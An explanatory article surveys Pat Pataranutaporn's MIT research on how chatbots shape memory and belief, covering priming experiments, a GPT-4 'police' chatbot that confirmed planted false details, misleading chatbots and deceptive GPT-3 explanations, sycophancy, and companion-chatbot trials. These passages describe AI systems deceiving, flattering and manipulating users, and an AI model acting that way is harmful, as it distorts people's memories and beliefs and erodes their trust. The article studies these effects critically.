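# Pat Pataranutaporn on AI companions, AI-induced false memories and human-AI psychology

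## Pataranutaporn's career and the question behind his research

Pat Pataranutaporn is a researcher at the MIT Media Lab who studies how AI systems affect what people remember, believe and feel. He is known for experiments in which chatbots led people to form false memories, studies of people who use chatbots as companions, and AI systems he designed to help people think and learn. He did nearly all of this work with collaborators, most often Pattie Maes, the professor of media technology who supervised his doctorate.

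He wrote an MIT thesis on wearable biological laboratories in 2020 and then a doctoral dissertation in Maes's research group, Fluid Interfaces. He used the dissertation's title, *Cyborg Psychology* (2024), as the name for studying how AI systems influence human psychological processes and using the findings to design better systems. After working as a postdoctoral researcher in the same group, he became an assistant professor of media arts and sciences at the MIT Media Lab on 1 September 2025. He now heads his own research group, also called Cyborg Psychology. He and Maes also direct Advancing Humans with AI, a programme that the MIT Media Lab launched on 10 April 2025, arguing that developers spend enormous sums on what AI can do and far less on how people respond to it. In October 2026 the programme released ImpactBench, an open benchmark of AI's effects on human well-being.

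Most of his studies concern how the design of an AI system and the beliefs of its user together shape the user's mind. A chatbot's wording can change what a person believes, and the person's beliefs about the chatbot change what they type and therefore how it replies. In Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023), Maes called AI a "human-plus-AI problem" whose outcomes depend on the person's response as well as on the quality of the software.

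### False memory, sycophancy and companion chatbots

A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen or happened differently. Much of the laboratory work on false memories builds on *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* by Loftus and Palmer (1974). They showed 45 students films of car collisions and asked how fast the cars were going, changing only the verb in the question. Students who read that the cars "smashed" into each other estimated 40.8 miles per hour on average, and those who read "contacted" estimated 31.8.

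That difference need not involve memory at all, since the verb might sway the guess of someone unsure whether the speed was 30 or 40. So Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment with 150 students and asked them, a week after the film, whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Of the 50 students who had read "smashed", 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed. Loftus and Palmer proposed that people merge what they saw with what they learn later, and can then no longer tell which details came from which source.

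Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, in which false details that a person encounters after an event, for example in a leading question, become part of their memory of it. It is among the more reliable findings in psychology. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, count hundreds of replications, possibly thousands, and note that warning people about misinformation usually weakens the effect. In their own experiment, on memory for one of several similar events, a warning helped when people had to recognise details but not when they had to recall them. Elizabeth Loftus later joined Pataranutaporn and Maes in experiments in which a chatbot asked the questions.

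Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For example, a sycophantic chatbot might praise a poor business plan because its author is clearly proud of it. This matters for Pataranutaporn's question because when a system agrees with users, their own beliefs appear to have outside support.

A companion chatbot is one that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its makers built it for that. Replika and Character.AI were built for this purpose and have millions of users, according to Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) in *Future You*. People sometimes tell such chatbots more than they tell other people. Pataranutaporn and his co-authors have studied companion use through a survey, a trial and usage data. In a 2024 essay, he and his MIT colleague Robert Mahari warned of "addictive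 intelligence", AI that hooks people by adapting to their desires.

### The 2023 priming experiment

The most direct test of how a user's beliefs matter is an experiment on priming, which means giving people information that shapes how they perceive what follows. Pataranutaporn ran it with fellow MIT graduate student Ruby Liu, Ed Finn of Arizona State University, and Maes, and they published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

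They recruited 310 people to try out a chatbot for mental health support and judge whether they would recommend it to a friend. Before the conversation, each person read one of three randomly assigned descriptions. According to Scientific American, one described the chatbot as an ordinary text-completion program with no motives, another as trained by its makers to have empathy, and the third as manipulative and acting nice merely to sell a service. The descriptions had no bearing on the software. Of the participants, 160 talked to a chatbot running on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and 150 to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that builds its replies by fixed rules. After a session of 10 to 30 minutes, everyone said what motive they thought the chatbot had and rated it on scales from 1 to 7.

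Most people accepted a kind or neutral description of the chatbot. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told that the chatbot cared believed what they had been told, compared with 79% of those told that it had no motives and only 44% of those warned of manipulation. Liu's explanation was that a warning makes people suspicious in general and leaves them to form their own opinion.

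The 44% is probably too high. In the supplementary data to Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, the average ratings from GPT-3 users who saw manipulation all match multiples of one sixteenth, as they would if 16 people gave them. Those 16 came from all three groups. Even if all of them had read the warning, they would make up only about a third of the roughly fifty GPT-3 users who read it. The same calculation gives just 15 people who found ELIZA caring, so the 88% can describe only the people who talked to GPT-3.

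The descriptions also changed how people rated the language model. These are the average scores by what people had read:

| Rating (1 to 7) | Told it cared | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3: effective in giving mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
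| ELIZA: empathetic | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| ELIZA: effective in giving mental health advice | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

Participants were randomly assigned a description, so apart from random variation, the descriptions must have caused the differences for GPT-3. Random variation is unlikely to explain the differences in trust and empathy, since differences that large would occur only about once in two thousand experiments if the descriptions had no effect (p = 0.0005 and 0.0004). Those two results are strong enough to hold up even though the researchers compared the groups on 22 measures, but the result for mental health advice (p = 0.019) is not. Most of the difference came from the caring description, which raised empathy scores by more than a point over the neutral one. The warning lowered trust but left scores for empathy and mental health advice close to those for the neutral description.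 The groups did not reliably differ on whether the chatbot was generally helpful.

The descriptions made no reliable difference to any of these scores for ELIZA. Its users found it repetitive and often nonsensical, with average ratings above 6 out of 7 for both. Being told that a program is empathetic probably has little effect when it keeps failing to follow the conversation, whereas GPT-3 was fluent enough for people to read a motive into its replies. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues concluded that priming has a stronger effect with more sophisticated AI. Two programs more than fifty years apart are weak evidence for a general trend, but they do show that a description alone is not enough to change how people rate a program.

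### How user and chatbot reinforced each other's tone

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. A friendly user therefore tends to get a warmer answer, while a curt or suspicious user tends to get a cooler one, which can seem to confirm the suspicion. To look for this feedback loop, the researchers used two automatic tools, VADER and TextBlob, to score how positive or negative the wording of each message was, then checked whether the scores rose or fell during the conversation.

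Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot manipulative, both sides' messages grew more negative with both tools, though a message's place in the conversation accounted for only about 1 to 3% of the variation in tone. Among those who thought it caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive, a trend that was statistically significant (p below 0.05) with TextBlob and narrowly missed significance with VADER. The users' own messages showed no upward trend with either tool. ELIZA's replies showed no reliable trend in any group, as expected of a program with fixed rules. Pataranutaporn has described the loop as running in both directions, and in an interview excerpted by MIT News he spoke of an AI that ends up "much more positive" when people think it caring, but the data support the downward spiral much better than the upward one.

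Another weakness of the tone analysis is that it sorts people by the motive they saw in the chatbot at the end, not by the description they were randomly assigned. Someone whose conversation went badly for some other reason might have decided afterwards that the chatbot was manipulative, in which case the souring tone caused the belief. The same problem affects the most striking contrast in the ratings, between an average trust score of 5.17 from GPT-3 users who saw a caring motive and 2.38 from those who saw a manipulative one. The 2.38 score and the downward spiral both rest on about 16 people.

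The ratings by description avoid that problem but have other limits. The researchers told people what to expect and then asked them what they had found, so some participants may have repeated the description without much believing it. Participants were testing a service for a friend rather than seeking help in distress, and the researchers did not measure whether their mental health changed. Each person had only one conversation, and months of use could weaken or entrench a first impression. The abstract on the MIT Media Lab site leaves long-term effects to later work.

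Still, if one sentence of introduction can raise trust in an unchanged chatbot, a company can make its chatbot seem more caring or capable than it is, and users may follow bad advice as a result. Maes suggested also using introductions to make people more cautious, by telling them in advance that AI systems make things up and have biases. The low acceptance of the negative description gives some reason to doubt how well that would work.

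### Future You, a system meant to help

Pataranutaporn also builds systems that use a person's beliefs about a chatbot for that person's benefit. His dissertation includes the Wearable Reasoner, a device meant to help people judge arguments, and virtual characters meant to motivate learners. The best known is Future You, a website where people chat with a simulation of themselves at 60. It has spread to more than 100 countries according to his MIT Media Lab profile, and more than 190 according to the announcement of his professorship.

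The aim is to strengthen future self-continuity, or how connected a person feels to who they will be years from now. Earlier research linked a stronger connection to more saving and better academic performance and mental health. *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) describes how users of the system first answer questions about their lives, including turning points and low points, and about what they hope to have done by 60. An image model ages their portrait, adding wrinkles and white hair. The language model GPT-3.5 then expands their answers into a backstory of "future memories". A user who hopes to teach biology in Boston might meet a retired teacher who recalls helping a struggling student pass the class. The character uses phrases such as "when I was your age" and mentions that the real future may turn out differently.

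To test Future You, the researchers randomly assigned people aged 18 to 30 to one of four conditions and analysed data from 344 of them. One group answered the questions and talked to their simulated future self for 10 to 30 minutes. The others talked to a generic chatbot, answered the questions without chatting, or did neither. Future self-continuity rose by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale with Future You, 0.22 with the questions alone and 0.06 with the generic chatbot, and did not rise in the group that did neither. The increase with Future You was reliably larger than the change in each of the other groups.

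The result for anxiety, which comes first in the paper's title, is less secure. Anxiety fell by 0.68 points with Future You and rose by 0.21 in the group that used neither chatbot, a clear difference. But it also fell by 0.12 with the generic chatbot, and the difference between the two chatbots narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The generic chatbot also reduced negative emotion overall, so part of the relief may come from having any conversation. Optimism, self-esteem and concern for future consequences did not reliably change in any group. The researchers took their measurements straight after the session, so the study doesn't show whether the sense of connection lasts or leads anyone to save more or study harder. They also warned of risks, including that a wrong picture of the future could harm present choices and that people could come to rely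 on the system for decisions.

Albrecht and colleagues, including Pataranutaporn and Maes, later tested how much the form of the simulated self matters. Each of 92 participants had a seven-minute conversation with a future self in text, a future self with a voice, a talking avatar with an aged face, or a neutral voice chatbot. All three future selves strengthened self-continuity more than the neutral chatbot did, with no significant difference among the three. People who found the conversation more persuasive and realistic tended to gain more self-continuity, whatever the form. But with only about 23 people in each condition, the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the face or the voice.

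## Laboratory experiments on false memories and false beliefs

Users of Future You know that a language model made up the memories their older self recounts. In other experiments, Pataranutaporn and his colleagues gave people false details without telling them the details were false, then checked whether people came to remember or believe them.

### The witness experiment

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, adapted the classic misinformation experiment to use a chatbot interviewer. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery at a shop, with no pause button. Everyone then played Pac-Man for two and a half minutes to create a delay before the questions.

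Participants then went through one of four randomly assigned conditions, with 50 people in each. The control group answered no questions at this point. The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false premise. One was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The other two groups got the same 25 questions from what the researchers called an AI police chatbot. One group used a scripted version that went straight to the next question after each answer. The other used a generative version, running on GPT-4, that first commented on the answer.

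When one participant answered yes to the question about the car, the generative chatbot replied that this was correct, added that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle and perhaps the robbers' faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail. By then, the participant had encountered several mentions of the nonexistent car, along with what appeared to be confirmation from the police.

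After another short break, all four groups rated 25 statements about what they had seen, from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five of the statements were about the false details, such as whether the robbers had come by car or had a tattoo. The researchers counted any answer above 4 on those five as a false memory. About a week later, 194 of the 200 people rated the same statements again.

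| Condition | False details remembered at once | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five details, not of people. Chan and colleagues write in places that the generative chatbot misled 36.4% of users, but the figure means that users accepted an average of 1.82 of the five details.

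In the immediate test, people who had talked to the generative chatbot had about 3.4 times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. They also had more than people who had talked to the scripted chatbot (p = 0.04). The scripted chatbot and survey groups did not differ significantly, so a supposed police chatbot made little difference when it only asked questions.

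A week later, the ratio of false memories in the generative group to those in the control group had fallen to 1.8, because the control group's false memories had nearly doubled. The generative group's had hardly changed, which Chan and colleagues take as a sign that the false memories induced by the chatbot were stable. The first memory test may have caused the control group's increase, since it asked them about a car and a tattoo that nobody had mentioned to them before. The generative group still had reliably more false memories than the control group (p = 0.001), but no longer reliably more than the survey group (p = 0.15) or the scripted-chatbot group (p = 0.10). With about 50 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It gives good evidence that misleading questions with feedback still have an effect after a week, but only weak evidence that the feedback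 still adds to that effect.

The results for confidence are harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 3, average confidence in false memories was 1.02 in the generative chatbot group and 0.48 in the control group. The survey group (0.84) and the scripted chatbot group (0.81) fell in between, and neither differed reliably from the generative chatbot group. A week later, the generative group averaged 1.12 and the control group 0.68, still a reliable difference. But the researchers calculated confidence by subtracting 4 from the rating, so every false memory should score at least 1. An average below 1 is possible only if cases without a false memory were counted as zeros. The averages therefore partly reflect how many false memories people had, and a doubled score does not mean that people held each false memory twice as firmly. Confidence in true memories was about the same in all four groups.

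### What the chatbot's feedback contributed

The researchers, not GPT-4, made up the car and the tattoo. They wrote the misleading questions and told the model how to respond to the answers. If an answer matched the truth or the planted detail, the model was to call it consistent with the evidence. Otherwise, it was to say that the answer conflicted with the evidence or with what most people had said. The experiment therefore measures what a chatbot can do when someone sets it up to mislead, not how often ordinary chatbots distort memories through their own errors.

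Those instructions also make sycophancy a poor description of what happened, although Chan and colleagues use it to help explain their results. In one exchange, a participant wrote that they were not sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match the records and that a tattoo would have been easy to miss, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would have gone along with the participant's doubt. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

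Another problem is that only the generative chatbot gave feedback. Unlike the scripted chatbot, it used a language model, judged answers, repeated the false details and added new ones. Any of these differences could have caused the extra false memories. Loftus, a co-author, emphasized feedback when she spoke to The Atlantic: "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them." She added that positive feedback makes people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is true.

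Human interviewers can have the same effect. Zaragoza and colleagues showed in *Interviewing witnesses* (2001) that when an interviewer confirmed details that witnesses had been pressed to invent, the witnesses became more likely to remember them as real. Chan and colleagues cite that experiment but had no human interviewer in their own, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot is more dangerous than a police officer who asks the same leading questions and praises the answers. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Huang, Cheng and Rajaram in which false information from a social robot distorted memory about as much as false information from a person. Including a scripted chatbot with stock confirmations such as "that matches our evidence" would have helped to separate the effect of the language model from that of the feedback.

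It is also unclear how many of the false memories were actual memories rather than beliefs. The questions asked what people had seen, but someone who had just been told by a police chatbot that its records showed a tattoo might say yes because they trusted the records. The answers lasted a week, which makes it less likely that people were just being polite, but people can also believe something for a week without picturing it. In either case, the experiment altered details of an event that people had watched. Implanting a whole event is a bigger change, and psychologists have done it without AI. In a 2023 replication of Loftus's "lost in the mall" study, 35% of participants reported a false childhood memory of getting lost.

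Chan and colleagues predicted before the experiment that age, gender and education would influence how susceptible people were to false memories, but none of the three had a significant effect. They nevertheless count the prediction as supported, because other traits were linked to more false memories: less experience with chatbots, more experience with AI in general, and more interest in crime investigations. They tested these alongside more than a dozen other measures. Oddly, the two kinds of experience had opposite associations with false memories, which can happen by accident when overlapping measures go into the same statistical model. The links need confirming in new data before anyone uses them to judge which witnesses are at risk.

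### False details in conversations and pictures

Two further experiments by Pataranutaporn, Loftus, Maes and others did not use the police interview. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article and were divided into five groups. The control group did nothing further with the article. Two groups read an AI-written summary of it, one honest and one misleading, and the other two discussed it with either an honest or a misleading chatbot.

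In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, a report for the psychology news site PsyPost, Hedrih (2026) writes that the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in the UK. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and each condition had 36 people. Afterwards, participants said whether each of 15 points, ten real and five false, had appeared in the original article.

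The misleading chatbot mixed false details with accurate ones. According to the blog post *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, one of its messages mentioned a rumour that government security grants for small shops were a cover for surveillance, then asked what the reader thought about balancing security and privacy. As in the question about the robbers' car, the false claim is background to a question about something else, and a person can answer without considering the claim. Loftus described this to The Atlantic as one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory.

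People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories of any group and the fewest correct ones. According to the blog post, they had 2.92 times as many false memories as the control group. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih writes that this increase was small enough to be due to chance.

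The design removes two doubts about the witness experiment. People who talked to the honest chatbot did not have the same problem, so chatting about an event does not by itself distort memory. Nobody was grading witness statements either, so a chatbot can distort memory without acting as a police interviewer who tells people whether they are right. The comparison with the summary is harder to interpret, since a conversation may hold people's attention for longer or repeat a false detail more often than a short text does. The chatbot was again following instructions to mislead. The memory test came straight afterwards, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts.

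The results for confidence also differed from those of the witness experiment. Hedrih reports that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less sure of their correct memories than people in the honest conditions, and had the lowest confidence overall. The false information seems to have made people less certain in general, while the robbery witnesses were as sure of their true memories as everyone else.

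In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with no conversation. They gave 200 people in the United States two minutes to look through 24 photographs, including holiday snaps, news pictures and a portrait of an astronaut. After a game of Pac-Man, each person saw one of four sets: the same photographs, the photographs with 12 of them edited by AI, five-second AI-generated videos made from the originals, or videos made from the edited set. The edits included changing a bride's expression, a runner's ethnicity or the time of day, and adding a military vehicle to a street. Participants then answered questions about the original photographs while looking at versions with the important part covered.

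For the 12 photographs that the researchers edited for some groups, the control group, which saw the originals twice, gave false answers to 18.9% of the questions. The rate was 31.4% among people who saw the edited pictures and 38.7%, or 2.05 times the control rate, among those who saw videos of the edited pictures. People who saw videos of the unedited photographs gave false answers to 23.7% of the questions, not reliably more than the control group, so the false content mattered most. Turning the edited pictures into videos reliably reduced correct answers, but the researchers do not list the accompanying increase in false answers as significant. People who saw videos of the edited pictures were 1.19 times as confident in their false memories as the control group.

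The other 12 photographs served as a check, and the four groups did about equally well on them. The edits had therefore changed memory for the particular details that AI had altered, rather than simply making people careless or confused.

The researchers told all participants that the second set would contain "filtered" versions of the original images, and a label described the images as AI-enhanced. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that passive labels may not be enough to prevent false memories. False memories can form despite a label, but every group saw one, so the experiment cannot show how much the label helped. The label also gave no details of what had changed, and a more specific warning might work better.

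The experiment had no chatbot, so neither feedback nor a supposed police officer can explain this result. It also fits older research that used photographs faked by hand. In one such study, half the participants developed complete or partial false memories after seeing a doctored childhood photograph and doing guided imagery exercises over three interviews. Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that with AI, phones can now make such edits in seconds and sometimes do so automatically. They suggest that people could forget they had edited a photo and come to misremember their own lives. But their participants were looking at strangers' pictures that they had first seen minutes earlier, and memories of one's own wedding may be harder to change.

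### False explanations and medical advice

People can also believe something false without having a false memory. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and the participant could change the rating. The system was wrong about half the time. It gave 289 people only its verdict and gave the other 300 an explanation as well. GPT-3 had written these explanations by completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because". To support a false headline about a Planned Parenthood event called "Abort-a-Palooza", for example, it described a nationwide bus tour.

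A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by a further 0.32. A wrong verdict lowered belief in true headlines by an estimated 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. Because the researchers randomly assigned who got explanations, this is good evidence that a false explanation does more harm than a false verdict alone. They had picked the best of GPT-3's explanations, so the result applies more to polished falsehoods than to a model's unselected output.

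The paper's title makes a bolder claim, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones. Danry and colleagues did find a larger change, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, but they had not planned the comparison in advance. They also measured the size of the change regardless of direction. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. Some of the difference may exist because ratings had more room to change after deceptive explanations.

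Deceptive explanations for false headlines were less convincing when their conclusion did not follow from the facts they gave. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to spot bad arguments, though they did not test this. Higher scores on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive explanation.

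In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied how non-experts judge medical answers. Their 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, describes three experiments with about 100 people each. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the AI answers, which the researchers then sorted into high-accuracy (56%) and low-accuracy (44%) groups.

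Participants could not tell who had written an answer. They guessed right about half the time, as they would by tossing a coin. In the second experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing the source:

| Rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
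| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

High-accuracy AI answers scored reliably better than the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness. Low-accuracy AI answers did not reliably differ from the doctors' on any of the four ratings. Worryingly, people trusted these less accurate answers about as much as the doctors'.

How worrying that is depends on how bad those answers were. An answer with three verdicts of "maybe" accurate and one of "yes" could be put in the low-accuracy group, even though no physician had called it wrong. The physicians also appear to have known that they were grading AI. When Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians grade the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers much lower. Some of the trust that the title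 calls overtrust may therefore have been reasonable.

The doctors' answers were also a low standard for comparison. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors tend to write on such forums voluntarily and may not have given their best answers. Participants also found the doctors' answers harder to understand. The participants were imagining themselves as patients, and someone with a real symptom might look more closely or seek a second opinion.

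In the third experiment, the researchers randomly told people that the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor with AI assistance. As in the priming experiment, the description could change how much people trusted the same words. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more if they thought a doctor had written them, but the description made no reliable difference for low-accuracy answers.

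## A survey, a trial and usage data on AI companions

People use companion chatbots for months or years, far longer than any of the memory experiments lasted. Pataranutaporn and his colleagues have studied this use through a survey, a four-week trial, records of ChatGPT conversations and posts in an online community. They used random assignment only in the trial, where they assigned each person a kind of chatbot and conversation but let people decide how long to talk.

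### The survey of regular users

In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Most used Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI or Replika, usually for half an hour or less at a time. Curiosity about the technology made up 31% of the reasons people gave for starting, and companionship only 12%.

The researchers measured loneliness by asking people how often eight statements, such as "I feel left out", applied to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). People with longer sessions were very slightly lonelier (a correlation of 0.10, where 1 is the strongest possible). How often people used the chatbot had no detectable link to loneliness.

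Liu and colleagues then estimated the link between session length and loneliness while holding other factors constant, including personality, social network size and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences). Session length no longer reliably predicted loneliness (β = 0.060, p = 0.126). The β means that people whose sessions were longer by one standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary, were lonelier by 0.06 standard deviations. The link between problematic use and loneliness was nearly three times as strong (β = 0.166), and the links with neuroticism (0.358) and a small social network (−0.316 for network size) were stronger still.

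This does not rule out harm from long sessions. If they lead to problematic use, and problematic use makes people lonelier, then holding problematic use constant hides part of the harm. The researchers found a small indirect link between long sessions and loneliness through problematic use. But they surveyed people only once, so it is just as possible that lonely people are more prone to problematic use.

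The researchers also used an algorithm to sort the respondents into seven profiles. "Fulfilled dependent users", 18% of the sample, scored high on problematic use but were less lonely than average and felt that the chatbot had helped their social lives. "Lonely moderate users", 14% of the sample, scored about as high on problematic use but were lonely and had little contact with other people. Liu and colleagues conclude that similar usage can have very different outcomes. However, the fulfilled users had significantly longer sessions, so the two groups had similar problematic use scores but different amounts of use. The lonely users may also have been lonely before they started using the chatbot.

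The seven profiles are barely distinct. A silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group. The average here was −0.04, so a typical respondent fitted another profile about as well as their own. The groups do differ significantly in loneliness and problematic use, but sorting people by traits like these produces such differences even when there are no natural types. Liu and colleagues suggest tools to identify at-risk users, but these profiles overlap too much to base one on.

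### The trial with OpenAI

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* with OpenAI, which makes the chatbot they tested. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI and the other seven, including Pataranutaporn and Maes, at the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI removed personal details from the conversations before passing them to MIT. The team registered its main questions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later.

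The researchers enrolled 2,539 people in the United States, who agreed to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The analysis covered the 981 who completed the study. The rest dropped out or failed to meet its conditions, for example by missing the task three days in a row. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. In the system prompt, they instructed the model to be "formal, composed, and efficient" in the neutral voice and "delightful, spirited, and captivating" in the engaging one. They also randomly assigned the type of conversation: open-ended, personal (such as what the participant was grateful for) or non-personal (such as how history shaped technology).

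Participants filled in four questionnaires, and the researchers averaged the answers to each:

- Loneliness, from 1 to 4, used the same eight-item scale as the survey.
- Socialising, from 0 to 5, counted the relatives and friends whom people had recently seen or heard from, could confide in or could ask for help. A 0 meant nobody and a 5 meant nine or more.
- Emotional dependence, from 1 to 5, measured agreement with statements about needing the chatbot and being distressed without it, such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot."
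- Problematic use, from 1 to 5, covered things like losing sleep, hiding one's use from family and failing to cut down.

After a week, the average scores for dependence and problematic use were 1.45 and 1.20, close to the minimum. The researchers used these scores as the baseline, so their main analysis leaves out any effect on either measure that appeared in the first week.

The table gives differences in final scores, in scale points, after adjustment for starting score, usage time, age and gender:

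| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialising | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.040 | +0.012 | −0.074 | −0.029 |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.034 | +0.030 | −0.114 | −0.041 |
| Personal against open-ended talk | +0.032 | −0.012 | −0.058 | −0.030 |
| Non-personal against open-ended talk | +0.022 | −0.030 | +0.018 | +0.014 |
| Longer daily use (per standard deviation) | +0.034 | −0.054 | +0.106 | +0.040 |

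The first four rows compare randomly assigned groups. Fang and colleagues report that both voices significantly reduced loneliness, dependence and problematic use compared with text, and that personal talk slightly raised loneliness but lowered dependence and problematic use. These effects are all tiny. The largest, a 0.114-point drop in dependence, is about the same as one person in nine scoring one point lower.

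Several of these results may also be due to chance. The regression table lists 981 participants but 4,896 degrees of freedom, the number it would have if the analysis had counted everyone five times, once for each survey from the start to week four. Counting people repeatedly makes results look more certain than they are. Another table in the appendix, which also adjusts for people's traits, has margins of error more than twice as large. In that table, the engaging voice is still reliably associated with lower dependence and problematic use, but neither voice has a reliable effect on loneliness, and personal talk doesn't either. A third analysis, designed to handle repeated surveys, shows no significant effect of voice or topic on any of the four outcomes, although it includes early weeks when an effect would have had little time to develop. The evidence that the engaging voice lowers dependence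 is therefore modest, and the evidence that voice eases loneliness is weak.

Adjusting for usage time also favours voice. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who spent equal time leaves out any harm that a voice does by keeping them talking longer.

The last row of the table shows a correlation. People who spent more time with ChatGPT had worse scores on all four scales, and the link with dependence is strong enough to hold despite the doubts about the statistics. But the researchers did not assign anyone to talk for longer. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which does not account for someone who then had a bad month and turned to the chatbot because of it. Fang said in AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) that the direction of cause and effect was still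 an open question.

Participants in the trial used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how talking to a companion for hours affects people.

The trial also had no control group that went without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week, and so did socialising, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial can compare versions of ChatGPT, but it cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse for people than not using it.

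The trial and the survey both suggest that the link between time spent with chatbots and loneliness is very weak across users as a whole. Their estimates are similar, at about 0.04 standard deviations in the trial (0.034 points) and 0.06 in the survey, although only the trial's was statistically significant after adjustment. The two analyses adjusted for different things.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT outside the trial

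Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, examined how people used ChatGPT without instructions from researchers. The study had the same eleven authors as the trial, led this time by the OpenAI staff. To protect privacy, they had a language model label over 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name, without anyone reading them. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's live voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day.

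The power users' conversations contained more of every kind of cue. But even among roughly 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most showed most cues rarely or never. Each cue appeared regularly in the conversations of the top tenth of users for that cue, and in more than half of the conversations of a few people. An average over all users would therefore give little information about the people who rely on ChatGPT emotionally. Phang and colleagues also tracked power users over time and found that most did not become markedly more or less emotional in their use, although small groups did change in each direction.

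The team also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies. Only a minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend, though the proportion was slightly higher among power users. The researchers had both survey answers and suitable conversations for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend also tended to show more emotional cues, which gives some reassurance that the automatic labels pick up something real. However, the survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

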